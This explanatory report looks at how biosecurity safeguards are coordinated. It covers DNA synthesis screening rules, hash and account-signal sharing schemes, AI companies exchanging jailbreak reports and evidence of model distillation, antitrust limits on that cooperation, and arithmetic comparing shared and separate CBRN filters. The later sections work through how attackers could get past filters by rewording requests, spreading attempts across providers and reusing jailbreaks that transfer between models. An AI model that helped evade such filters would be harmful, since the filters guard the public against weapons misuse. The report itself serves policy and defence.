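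Semafor summarised the letter as a call for laws to stop people using AI to create bioweapons. But the AI executives who signed it were asking Congress to regulate companies that sell DNA and synthesisers, and the proposed duties would not apply to AI developers. The letter says that the case for screening holds whatever one thinks of AI, and that the evidence on present-day AI risk is "genuinely mixed". Leaders of Twist and another synthesis company, Ansa Biotechnologies, also signed, although a mandate would bind their companies. Both companies already pay for screening, and a mandate would make their less careful competitors pay as well.

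### Where the law stands

No US law requires every supplier to screen. The government first issued voluntary guidance in 2010 and later made screening a condition of federal research funding, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). An executive order of May 2025 told agencies to revise or replace those rules, which left suppliers unsure what would follow.

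The replacement came on November 5, 2026, 15 months after the deadline in the order. Anyone who receives federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, as well as benchtop synthesisers, from certified suppliers, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. The suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the sequence), verify their customers and keep records for at least eight years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. The table follows NTI's comparison of the policy with the previous rules.

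| | 2024 framework | November 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests the screening | Suppliers largely vouched for themselves. | The standards agency NIST verifies screening tools and red-teams both tools and suppliers. |
| Suspicious orders | The framework asked suppliers to report them. | Verified screeners also report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. |
| Benchtop synthesisers | The framework covered their sale. | The machine must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised. |

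NIST, a public agency, will also maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them, which are in effect part of the industry's shared filter. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. But privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from suppliers that don't screen. A later administration could also revise the policy, and NIST's work depends on funding.

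Both chambers of Congress have bipartisan bills. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced one in February that would require sellers to screen orders and customers, except for clearly harmless material, according to Mint's *AI is making bioweapons easier to design*. The letter's signatories asked Congress to act during the current session, but by mid-November NTI was aiming for action early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. California is considering its own bill. One signatory argues in The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that a patchwork of state rules would be easy to get around, and that a federal standard would need audits and consequences.

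Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt US standards to keep access to the American market, while the UK, the EU and New Zealand pursue measures of their own. She also warns of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains too much influence over the rules that govern it. The consortium has written screening rules since 2009, so its expertise is hard to do without. The Congressional Research Service says it is not yet clear how the consortium will fit the new policy into its protocol.

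### Hashes and the terrorism database

Online platforms often have to remove the same file thousands of times. To recognise copies, they use hashes, which are short fingerprints that a program calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, but altering a single pixel of a picture changes an ordinary hash completely. Platforms therefore also use perceptual hashes, which stay similar when a user crops, compresses or slightly recolours an image.

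Suppose a moderator at one company removes a video in which a terrorist group celebrates an attack. The company adds the video's hash to a shared database. When someone uploads a copy to another platform, that platform calculates the copy's hash, finds the match and can review or remove the video. The companies don't have to exchange the video, and nobody can watch it using only the hash.

Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced such a database in December 2016. The following year they founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which later became an independent non-profit. Its database grew to cover several hundred thousand distinct images and videos. Each platform applies its own rules and doesn't have to remove content that matches the database.

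Civil-liberties groups object that outsiders can't inspect the database's contents. In July 2020, Human Rights Watch and other organisations wrote to GIFCT's new director about its lack of transparency, its growing scope and the influence of governments. They were also concerned that lawful material would be lost, since a terrorist group's propaganda video may also be news footage or evidence of a war crime. Earlier that year, the legal scholar evelyn douek had called such arrangements "content cartels". She worried that a few large companies could set the limits of speech for the whole internet, and that smaller platforms would adopt their decisions without examining them.

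GIFCT at first based its database mainly on the United Nations' list of terrorist organisations. After a gunman livestreamed his attack on mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019, it began to include footage that attackers make of their own violence. In 2021 it announced that it would add attackers' manifestos, terrorist publications and certain web links. It expanded partly because the UN list concentrates on Islamist groups, so a database built on it largely missed far-right violence. This made it hard to satisfy both the critics who objected to bias and those who objected to expansion.

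GIFCT answers the complaints about secrecy with annual transparency reports, published definitions of what it includes, and a human rights assessment it commissioned from the consultancy BSR. It also stresses that members make their own decisions. These replies are only partly convincing. Published definitions show what should be in the database, but only someone who can compare hashes with the original files can find the mistakes. A small platform with few moderators may also remove every match automatically, even though it is formally free to decide for itself.

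### Lantern and signals about accounts

Hashes don't help much against a person who moves between services. An adult may approach a child in a game, continue the conversation on a messaging app and store abusive images on a third service. Each company sees only part of this. The Tech Coalition, an industry group that works against online child sexual abuse, launched Lantern in November 2023 to help companies connect what each of them sees. Discord, Google, Meta, Roblox and Snap were among the first to join.

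A company that finds a violation of its rules can upload signals, such as an email address, username, web link or phrase that abusers use. Another company can check its own service for these signals and investigate any matches. In a pilot, the file-hosting service Mega shared links with Meta, which then removed more than 10,000 profiles, pages and accounts.

According to the Tech Coalition, companies uploaded about 296,000 signals to Lantern in 2024, bringing the total to about 1.06 million, and took action against about 102,000 accounts that year. The Frontier Model Forum has published no comparable totals. The Lantern figures show that companies use the signals they receive, but give little information about accuracy. One signal can lead to several accounts, and the totals don't show how many people were wrongly reported or won an appeal.

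A mistaken flag could be very damaging, and exchanging signals could spread the mistake to other companies. In 2022 the New York Times described a father who had photographed his young son's groin for a doctor. Google's systems flagged the pictures, and he lost his account. The police cleared him, but Google refused to restore the account. Lantern did not exist then, but if Google had shared his email address through such a programme, he might have lost accounts at other companies too, without knowing where the accusation came from.

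The Tech Coalition replies that a signal isn't proof of abuse, and that a company must investigate under its own rules before it acts. It also commissioned BSR to assess the effect on human rights before the launch. Requiring an investigation is a sensible safeguard if companies follow it, but a reviewer who knows that a competitor has already reported someone may be less likely to give that person the benefit of the doubt.

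### Why a list cannot do a classifier's work

A hash database works because people keep sharing the same files. But someone who wants help with a weapon writes a new conversation, and the model writes a new answer. If two users ask the same question, one in English and one in French, their prompts may not share any words. A perceptual hash wouldn't connect them, because it measures how similar two files look, not what they mean.

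Even an exact match could be misleading, because a sentence's meaning may depend on earlier messages. For these reasons, a CBRN filter needs a classifier that can assess content it has never seen, and people to review difficult cases. Companies can share the rules and examples used to make these decisions, but a list of forbidden conversations isn't enough.

Gene synthesis falls between the two. Companies could list dangerous sequences fairly well when most orders resembled natural ones. AI-designed proteins make such lists less useful, and screening software increasingly has to assess what a sequence would do, which is closer to what a classifier does. If AI companies tried to build a list of dangerous prompts, they would therefore be copying a method that is becoming less reliable.

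Hashes still have some minor uses in AI. A company could use them to recognise a jailbreak prompt that people copy word for word from a website, or a known weapons manual that someone uploads. In principle, developers could also exchange hashes of the documents they remove from training data. But anyone who had those hashes could compare them with hashes of public web pages, so if the documents were easy to find, sharing the hashes could be almost as hazardous as sharing a list of the documents themselves.

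### Account signals and coordinated patches

Account signals carry over better, because a person who moves from one chatbot to another may keep the same email address, payment card or network of accounts. Lantern suggests a workable way to handle a banned user who moves to another AI company. The first company would send a few identifiers and the reason for the ban, and the second would check its own records before acting.

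AI companies would need a stricter standard than Lantern's for uploading a signal, because child sexual abuse is always a crime, while asking about a dangerous virus is legal and usually innocent. Most of a biology classifier's flags may be false alarms, so a company that shared every flagged account could bring many harmless users under suspicion at every participating service. A reviewer should therefore check the accounts before the company shares them, and the recipients would still have to investigate for themselves.

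AI companies can also coordinate patches, as the makers of DNA screening software did, but each company has more work to do. The researchers who redesigned the proteins had to reach only a few software makers, whereas a jailbreak may affect many models, including open-weight ones that nobody can update after download. Each company also has to adapt the fix to its own model and classifier. The attack examples are easier to reuse, because every company can run them before and after its repair and report both results, as the makers of the DNA tools could. An outside body like IBBIS could hold the examples so that developers could get them without belonging to the Frontier Model Forum.

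Gene synthesis also offers a warning about publishing which companies have the weakest screening. By 2030, the funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen and 90% to identify sequences of concern in realistic tests, according to *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad et al., 2026). It also wants "strategic ambiguity", meaning that a bad actor can't easily tell which supplier would let an order through.

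In a simplified calculation, if 80% of suppliers screened and each of those caught 90% of dangerous orders, a buyer who chose at random would fail 72% of the time, but a buyer who knew which suppliers didn't screen would hardly ever fail. FAR.AI's leaderboard gives chatbot users similar knowledge by naming the models that are easiest to jailbreak. It also puts pressure on their developers to improve, which a secret ranking would not. Publishing this information probably does less harm for AI models than for DNA suppliers, because an attacker can try every major chatbot in an afternoon and find out anyway. Trying to buy dangerous DNA takes longer, costs money and, if a verified screener flags the order under the new US policy, leads to a report to the federal authorities.

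## Sharing evidence of model copying, and what competition law allows

In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect Chinese competitors copying their models, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), which cited people familiar with the matter. The exchange has a safety purpose, because a copied model may keep the original's abilities but lose its filters. It also protects the companies' sales. The exchange has also shown that competition law makes the forum's members cautious.

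### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation trains a "student" model on the outputs of a more capable "teacher". Developers often use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from February 2026, calls distillation adversarial when someone does it through covert or indirect access, often in breach of the developer's terms. Copiers particularly want the reasoning a model writes before its final answer, and companies usually hide that reasoning. Copiers may ask for worked solutions to hard science problems, or have the teacher correct their own model's reasoning.

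A university might send the same prompts as a copier for honest reasons, so a company has to look for unusual patterns of use. Anthropic caught Chinese labs using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges, according to *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a summary by Senator Adam Schiff's office of a bill he is sponsoring. That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach. If a copier also divides its accounts among three companies, each company sees only part of the operation.

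The companies haven't said what they exchanged. The think tank CNAS has suggested account indicators, network origins, behavioural patterns and hashed prompts, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. Hashes could be more useful against copying than against weapons questions, because a copier may send the same prompts to several companies word for word.

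The exchange does not seem to have led to a joint response. The forum's director, Chris Meserole, told Congress in June that members "have not had a conversation about how to counter" copying because of antitrust concerns. He said that even discussing how to identify it had required a conservative legal approach.

### What the copy keeps and what it loses

The student model doesn't inherit the classifiers on the original developer's servers. It may learn to refuse some requests if the copier leaves refusals in the training data, but a copier has little reason to leave them in. Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, warned that once someone openly releases a distilled model, malicious actors can use its abilities without safeguards.

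The forum lists scientific reasoning among the abilities that copiers target and says that copying it may affect fields relevant to CBRN weapons, but gives no measurement of this effect. The original company's filters probably offer some protection, because answers blocked by a classifier never reach the training data of the copier's model. But a copier could still collect thousands of permitted answers about ordinary laboratory problems. The copier's model might combine the skill it learns from them with weapons-related facts from the rest of its training data, which its developer may not have filtered.

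The available figures measure how far some models lag behind others, but they don't isolate the effect of distillation or show how much dangerous biology a student model learns. Meserole said that US models once led foreign ones by 12–18 months, and that distillation had helped cut this to 4–6 months. The UK's AI Security Institute found that open-weight models' lag in cyber capabilities had shrunk from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026.

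White House official Michael Kratsios has said that the Chinese company Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop its Kimi K3 model. If he is right, Moonshot may have gained less in biology than in coding, because Fable's filters sent many biology questions to an older model before Anthropic loosened them in August. A filter that hinders legitimate biologists can therefore also make a model less useful to copy.

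### A channel that also protects revenue

Distillation lets a competitor obtain similar abilities at a fraction of the cost, so OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would have a commercial reason to stop it even if the copies were safe. All three also benefit when one of them catches a copier, because the copied model would compete with all of them.

Companies have much less incentive to report jailbreaks, because a company that reports a biology jailbreak admits that its own safeguards failed, while one that reports copying looks like a victim. Their willingness to share evidence of copying is therefore weak evidence that they would share embarrassing news about their filters. It shows that the forum's channel can work when everyone gains from using it, and the same contacts and legal procedures should also help with a biology report.

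The forum presents distillation mainly as a safety and security problem. That may be sincere, but companies also benefit commercially from preventing it, which makes it harder for them to claim legal protection on the grounds that their cooperation is purely about safety.

### The legal risk of agreeing with a rival

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law on agreements between competitors, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most such agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harms. They treat a few kinds as illegal per se, meaning that the companies can't defend them by pointing to good effects. Agreements to fix prices or limit output usually fall into this group, as Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*

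Safety is not a reliable defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineering association argued that competitive bidding would lower the quality of engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to measures against catastrophic AI risk, but a company would have to litigate for years to find out. If it lost, it could have to pay three times the damage it had caused. State attorneys general can sue even if federal officials choose not to.

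The table applies these rules to four agreements that companies might make about CBRN filters. The ratings are estimates, since the legal outcome would depend on the details.

| Agreement | Antitrust risk | Why | What would increase the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing on a jailbreak report | Low | The companies share technical information, and each decides how to respond. | The report also reveals customers, costs or launch plans. |
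| Adopting a common definition of dangerous biology | Low to moderate | Each company can still choose its own filter and cut-off. | Rivals have to meet the definition to sell their models but have no say in it. |
| Agreeing to refuse the same categories of request | Moderate to high | The companies stop competing over what their models will answer. | The categories include legitimate research, or the companies punish anyone who leaves the agreement. |
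| Agreeing to delay a release until a filter is ready | High | The companies jointly restrict the supply of a product. | The agreement has fixed terms, checks and penalties. |

A jailbreak report is similar to the exchanges of cyber-threat information that US authorities already accept. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* classes model vulnerabilities, malicious uses and defensive techniques with this safer kind of information. It describes discussions of model capabilities as riskier under antitrust law, because they can affect product design and strategy. The forum's agreement also covers capabilities of concern, so a warning that an unreleased model is unusually good at virology probably needs more legal care than a jailbreak report.

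A common definition is riskier because it can become a condition for selling a model. Suppose meeting it costs $10 million a year. A company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.02% of its revenue, but a start-up with $20 million would spend half. The definition might still be justified, but the large companies that wrote it would gain an advantage over the start-up.

If companies agreed to refuse the same requests, a biologist or an attacker blocked by one company's filter could not get an answer by switching to another company in the agreement. An agreement that covered only explicit weapons instructions would probably be easier to defend than one that also covered dual-use virology. Companies would be safest sharing the definition and deciding separately what to refuse.

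The same goes for delaying a release. If Company A's biology filter needs six more weeks, A can delay its model on its own without breaking Section 1. If Company B agrees to wait too, A loses no customers to B, but customers can't buy either model in the meantime. Even with a good reason, that agreement looks like an output restriction.

Felstead discusses a scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under it, a developer whose model fails a dangerous-capability test pauses work and notifies the other developers, which then pause similar models. If each company contracted separately with an independent auditor, the scheme would be easier to defend than a direct agreement, but one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product. The commitments, checks and penalties that would make a pause effective would also help to prove that the companies had an agreement.

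### Withdrawn guidance and a temporary law

In 2014, companies had similar doubts about sharing cybersecurity information. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce federal antitrust law, responded that antitrust should not be "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". Their statement covered technical information such as threat signatures and defensive measures. It did not endorse discussions of prices, output or business plans, so it supports sharing a jailbreak far more clearly than coordinating a release.

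Congress went further with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, under which sharing cyber-threat indicators and defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes doesn't violate antitrust law. The act has since become a rather unstable basis for cooperation. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports that it lapsed in autumn 2025 and again in early 2026. DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026) reports that a temporary extension keeps it in force until December 11, 2026.

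The House passed a renewal of the cyber information-sharing law through 2035 as part of its defence bill, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. In the Senate, Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, wants any long-term renewal to include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

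Even if the act were renewed permanently, it might not protect reports about CBRN jailbreaks. Just Security considers it too focused on traditional cybersecurity to cover AI risks, while *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) sees some merit in the argument that it could cover relevant AI research. A report about a technique for stealing a model's weights would fit the act better than a report about a technique for getting answers about biological viruses.

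Companies also lost more general guidance in December 2024, when the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The guidelines described "safety zones" for arrangements unlikely to harm competition. The agencies considered them outdated, but Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, voted against withdrawing them. In February 2026 the agencies asked the public what should replace them. Respondents including the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked for clear protection for AI safety and cybersecurity work.

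Stanley Woodward, who leads the Justice Department's antitrust work, said in September that existing law could accommodate safety cooperation and invited AI companies to bring him specific concerns. The department was reportedly considering updated guidance. It issued AI guidance on December 3, but that document covers how prosecutors judge companies' compliance programmes, according to STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026).

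Companies can already ask the department to review a proposed collaboration, but an answer often takes months. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research some protection under antitrust law and can limit damages to the actual loss. But it excludes agreements that restrict output, so it would help companies that build a biology test together but not companies that agree to delay a launch.

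### European rules

EU law makes a similar distinction. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, but exempts those that promote technical or economic progress and share the benefits fairly with consumers. The restriction must also be necessary and leave substantial competition in place. Felstead notes that the EU considers joint research most likely to bring progress when the partners contribute complementary skills or assets. A project in which one company contributed virology expertise and another contributed jailbreak data would fit this description well.

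In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. An agreement between AI companies on a minimum detection rate would still leave each free to build a better filter, but an understanding that nobody would exceed the minimum would be much harder to defend.

Dominant companies face further limits on excluding competitors. The Commission adopted new guidance on these limits in the third quarter of 2026, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). The guidance could apply if a dominant developer used a safety standard to keep smaller rivals out.

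### A proposed exemption for AI safety

In July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff (Democrat) and Jim Banks (Republican) introduced a bill that would protect some of this cooperation. A bipartisan group in the House introduced a companion bill. The Senate bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), would let companies exchange information and assistance about several AI security risks, including the risk that AI will substantially help someone develop a CBRN weapon. Recipients would need internal controls to limit other uses of what they received.

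The bill would clearly help with jailbreak reports and probably with work on a common definition. It would also let companies agree to delay or limit a model if they first sent the Justice Department a written notice explaining the risk and the scope of the restriction. An agreement to refuse the same requests might qualify as a limit on use, although the bill doesn't mention refusals.

A company that relied on the exemption would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing a covered risk. Only an insubstantial part of the action could serve other purposes. This could be a problem for a joint effort against distillation, because protecting revenue is a substantial benefit. The company would have to raise the exemption as a defence in court, so the bill might help it win a lawsuit but not avoid one.

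Schiff's office says that price-fixing, market allocation, boycotts and monopolisation would remain illegal. The text explicitly excludes them only from the protection for sharing information, but companies that agreed to a delay would still have to meet the exclusive-purpose test. The government could also seek to stop a delay that was likely to increase AI security risks overall.

The notices would go to the Justice Department, which would not have to approve them. The public could not obtain them under freedom-of-information law, so a start-up harmed by the agreement might not know it existed. It makes sense to keep the details of a biological risk confidential, but Congress could amend the bill to make the department publish the companies' names and the length of the delay, which need not reveal the flaw.

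The bill's supporters include Google, which would benefit from it. AIP's bill tracker page, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026), lists no Senate action after the bill's introduction on July 23.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's chief executive attended but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The companies promised internal controls over risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, with an internal team, an outside evaluator and a board committee to check those controls.

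The accord doesn't change the law. It is voluntary and unenforceable, and it doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. The commitments quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* don't mention antitrust protection. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but that wouldn't stop a customer or a state from suing.

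The signatories also agreed to meet and establish safety standards and best practices. The president's signature may make federal enforcement against these meetings less likely, but it doesn't determine what the companies can legally agree to there. They could probably compare ways of testing a chemical filter with little legal risk. If they discussed when each would release its next model, they would still need the same legal advice.

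### Whether the law is the real obstacle

In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower AI development and said the government would need to issue a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, thought the three companies didn't need a waiver to talk about safety, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. By October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown, Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

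A Just Security article argues that legal doubt does prevent useful work. Researchers may need to contact a rival quickly, but in-house lawyers can't easily authorise this without a slow review of the facts. A small start-up may not be able to afford the review. The article comes from members of the Law Reform Institute, which advised the bill's sponsors, but Meserole's testimony supports its account of how cautious the forum's members have been about distillation.

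Others think that the companies exaggerate the problem. Jonathan Kanter, who formerly led the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that legitimate cooperation on safety and security needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, antitrust lawyer Evan Miller says that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. The Frontier Model Forum's record supports this view to some extent. Its members have exchanged jailbreaks for more than a year, and it says that its legal and technical arrangements ensure antitrust compliance.

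Both sides are partly right, because they are often talking about different agreements. Legal doubt is a weak reason to keep a biology jailbreak secret, but a good reason to hesitate before agreeing with competitors to delay a model. Legal 500 reports a new lawsuit alleging that leading AI developers coordinated to slow progress, so companies face a risk of private litigation even if this suit fails. Federal guidance might persuade a court in such a case, but it couldn't bind private plaintiffs.

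In September, Ferguson raised a different objection, saying "everyone should be deeply suspicious" when companies seek both new regulations and an antitrust exemption, because they may be trying to protect themselves from competition. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, also objected to letting a few commercially aligned companies write the rules under an antitrust waiver.

Ordinary safety standards also raise this concern. In *The “Safety” Cartel*, aicentral argues that a company helping to set a safety threshold can influence whether and when a rival's model reaches the market. For example, the largest developers might define dangerous biology so broadly that a start-up's AI laboratory assistant fails the test, while their own vetted-access programmes let approved scientists use similar features. This definition would protect the public from some attackers, but it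 would also shield the developers from competition by the start-up.

A broad exemption would make this abuse harder to challenge. Companies could reduce the danger by letting outsiders help write the definition, publishing as much of it as is safe, and letting each developer meet it in its own way. These precautions would also make the agreement easier to defend under existing law, because smaller rivals could use the definition and every company would still decide for itself what to sell.

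## What one common standard gains and costs

A common standard could range from six companies using the same test questions to six companies running the same filter. Sharing a filter is riskier under competition law, and so far companies have mostly shared definitions and tests.

| Case | What companies shared | With whom | Did anyone test the filter? | Known use by another company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
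| The forum's agreement | Jailbreak collections and other safety information | The six members | Nobody has published a test. | The forum reports improvements but names no company. |
| Biology definitions and tests | Threshold wording, reporting tiers and a virology test | The public for the papers, approved users for the test | The virology test measures a model's knowledge, not its filter. | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all reported virology scores. |
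| Nuclear classifier | An "approach", which Anthropic promised to share | The forum | Anthropic and NNSA tested it on about 300 synthetic prompts. | None |
| Constitutional Classifiers | A method and sample rules for chemical weapons | The public | Anthropic and paid outsiders attacked it for thousands of hours. | Astroware, a small developer |
| Training-data filters | Research code for a harmless stand-in subject | The public | Researchers tested filters on fairly small models. | None |
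| Jailbreak scale | A draft scale for cyber jailbreaks | The public, for comment | The scale rates attacks and is still on trial. | None for CBRN |
| Evidence of model copying | Signs that someone is copying a model | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | This case involves no CBRN filter. | Three companies take part, but the results are unknown. |
| Gene synthesis | A screening protocol, free software and a joint patch | Suppliers and software makers | Researchers tried over 75,000 redesigned proteins. | Software makers installed the patch. |
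| Online platforms | File hashes and signals about accounts | Members of two industry schemes | The schemes publish little about accuracy. | Meta removed over 10,000 profiles, pages and accounts using another company's links. |

In the AI cases, the filters that large rivals say they use differ from those with published test results. The virology test is the clearest example of a tool several of them have adopted, but it doesn't measure a filter. The exchange about copying is only partly confirmed. OpenAI acknowledged taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the forum declined to comment, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. Gene synthesis is the only case with both a published test and known adoption by competitors. Its software makers had a narrower task, since they were all comparing sequences with known hazards.

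### One filter or six

Suppose a person needs one dangerous answer and can ask six companies' models for it. Each company's filter misses 5% of such questions, and the filters fail independently. The chance that all six catch the question is 0.95⁶, or about 74%, so the person has about a 26% chance of getting an answer from at least one. If one filter misses 50% instead, that chance rises to about 61%. If all six companies share one filter that misses 5%, the models all refuse or all answer, and the chance is 5%.

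This argument for a shared filter allows for only one attempt at each company. If each new wording of the question had its own 5% chance of getting through, at least one of six wordings would get through the shared filter 26% of the time, which is also how often one wording would get through at least one of six separate filters. After 14 wordings, the person would have a better than even chance of success. Real attempts are less independent, because a filter that recognises a subject will often recognise it in other words too. But the person could spread the attempts across six companies, and unless the companies also shared information about accounts, each would see only two or three of the 14.

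A weak filter is even less effective against repeated attempts. If a filter misses half of all dangerous questions, someone who tries six times has about a 98% chance of getting through at least once. Improving the filter until it misses 5% would cut that chance to 26%. The companies could achieve this by agreeing on a common test and a minimum score, while each kept its own filter. Most of the benefit of a common standard may therefore come from improving the worst filter, and an agreement to do that is also easier to defend legally.

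A shared filter would also change how many people get through. Suppose 100 people each put one question to all six models. With a 5% miss rate, the models would answer an average of 30 of the 600 prompts, whether or not they shared a filter. With separate filters, about 26 people would get at least one answer. With a shared filter, about 5 people would, but each would get it from all six models. The shared filter is better if one answer is enough to do harm, but worse if the harm takes a long series of answers, because a person who finds a technique that beats it can use that technique on the most capable model as well as the least protected one.

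An advantage of a shared filter is that one patch can repair it for every company. Suppose a new technique works on the models of six companies, which would need between 3 and 40 days to block it if they worked separately. An attacker could keep using the slowest company's model for 40 days. If one team repaired a shared filter in 8 days and every company installed the patch immediately, the attacker would have 8 days instead of 40. In practice, each company would want to test the patch on its own model before installing it, and a hasty patch could cause all six companies' models to start refusing legitimate biologists at once.

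### How far jailbreaks transfer between models

The 26% figure assumes that the filters fail independently, meaning a technique that got past one filter would get past the next only 5% of the time. Research on jailbreaks suggests that the real rate could be much higher. In *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences, the most transferable attack compared worked on other models about 43% of the time on average.

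How well attacks transfer between models also varies widely. In *JailBound* (2026), researchers developed attacks on one open-weight model and tried them on many others. The average transfer rate was 24% for one of Meta's models and about 57% for a larger model from the original's family. Closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI had the lowest rates, with Google's Gemini models in between. Practising on an open model therefore gives an attacker some advantage against closed ones, but perhaps not much against the best defended.

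Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, offer a partial explanation. They found that whether a jailbreak transfers from one model to another depends on how strong it is against the first and how similarly the two represent text internally. Making one model more like another increased transfer. They studied models, not the separate classifiers that companies put around them, but the same might well happen to classifiers. If six companies trained their classifiers on the same rules and synthetic examples, those classifiers would probably miss more of the same prompts, even if no company shared its weights.

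The calculation can allow for some of this. Suppose each filter still misses 5%, but two in every five misses come from techniques that beat all six, roughly in line with the 43% figure. The chance of getting at least one answer then falls from 26% to about 19%. A shared filter would still reduce it to 5%, but the companies would lose less independence than the simple version implies, because their filters already share some weaknesses. The 43% is a success rate against models, so applying it to filters is only a guess.

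Defenders may also be able to benefit from jailbreaks transferring between models. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) examines whether jailbreaks that work on large models also work on small ones, and whether a safeguard could use this to catch a prompt before the large model answers it. If so, companies could share a small model to flag jailbreaks and keep their own filters as a further layer.

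### Companies outside the forum

So far the calculation has covered only six models, as if the forum's six members were the only developers. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, so at least six of them must be outside the forum. The count doesn't show how many of them have a working CBRN filter.

SpaceXAI shows how poorly membership predicts quality. Its Grok 4.20 was the best of 19 models at distinguishing risky protein-design requests from harmless ones in Weidener and colleagues' benchmark. A later version, Grok 4.5, had by far the most universal jailbreaks in FAR.AI's tests. A company can evidently be good at recognising openly dangerous requests but poor at resisting disguised ones.

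Chinese developers are harder to include. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* says that they have much worse safety practices than American companies and tend to release their models' weights. Transformer, a newsletter that favours export controls, offers this as a general judgement without measurements. Employees of Alibaba and ByteDance helped draw up the Singapore proposals for shared training-data filters, so there is some willingness to discuss the subject. But three of the forum's members also use it to detect copying by Chinese companies, which would make it awkward to invite those companies to join.

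Supporters of open-weight models have begun to organise separately. In July 2026 Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, which at least 38 companies have joined, including SpaceX, IBM, Hugging Face and Abu Dhabi's G42, according to The National's *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia* (2026). The alliance focuses on cyber security and is not a counterpart to the forum's work on weapons. Microsoft, a founder of the forum, signed a letter endorsing open-weight models shortly before the alliance launched, so the two camps overlap.

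How much the outsiders matter depends on how far behind they are. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Dario Amodei put the gap between US and Chinese models at six to 12 months at the end of November 2026. Chris Meserole put it at four to six months in June. Mid-2026 estimates for open-weight models in general range from three to 12 months, depending on the ability. None of these figures is specific to biology or chemistry, so the gap in those fields, which matters most for CBRN filters, could be shorter or longer.

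### Whether the risk falls or moves

The table adds a seventh model to the calculation. It belongs to an outsider, and its filter misses half of all dangerous questions and fails independently of the other filters.

| Members' filters | Chance of an answer from the six members | Chance with the outsider included |
|---|---|---|
| Six separate filters, each missing 5% | 26% | 63% |
| Five filters missing 5% and one missing 50% | 61% | 81% |
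| One shared filter missing 5% | 5% | 53% |

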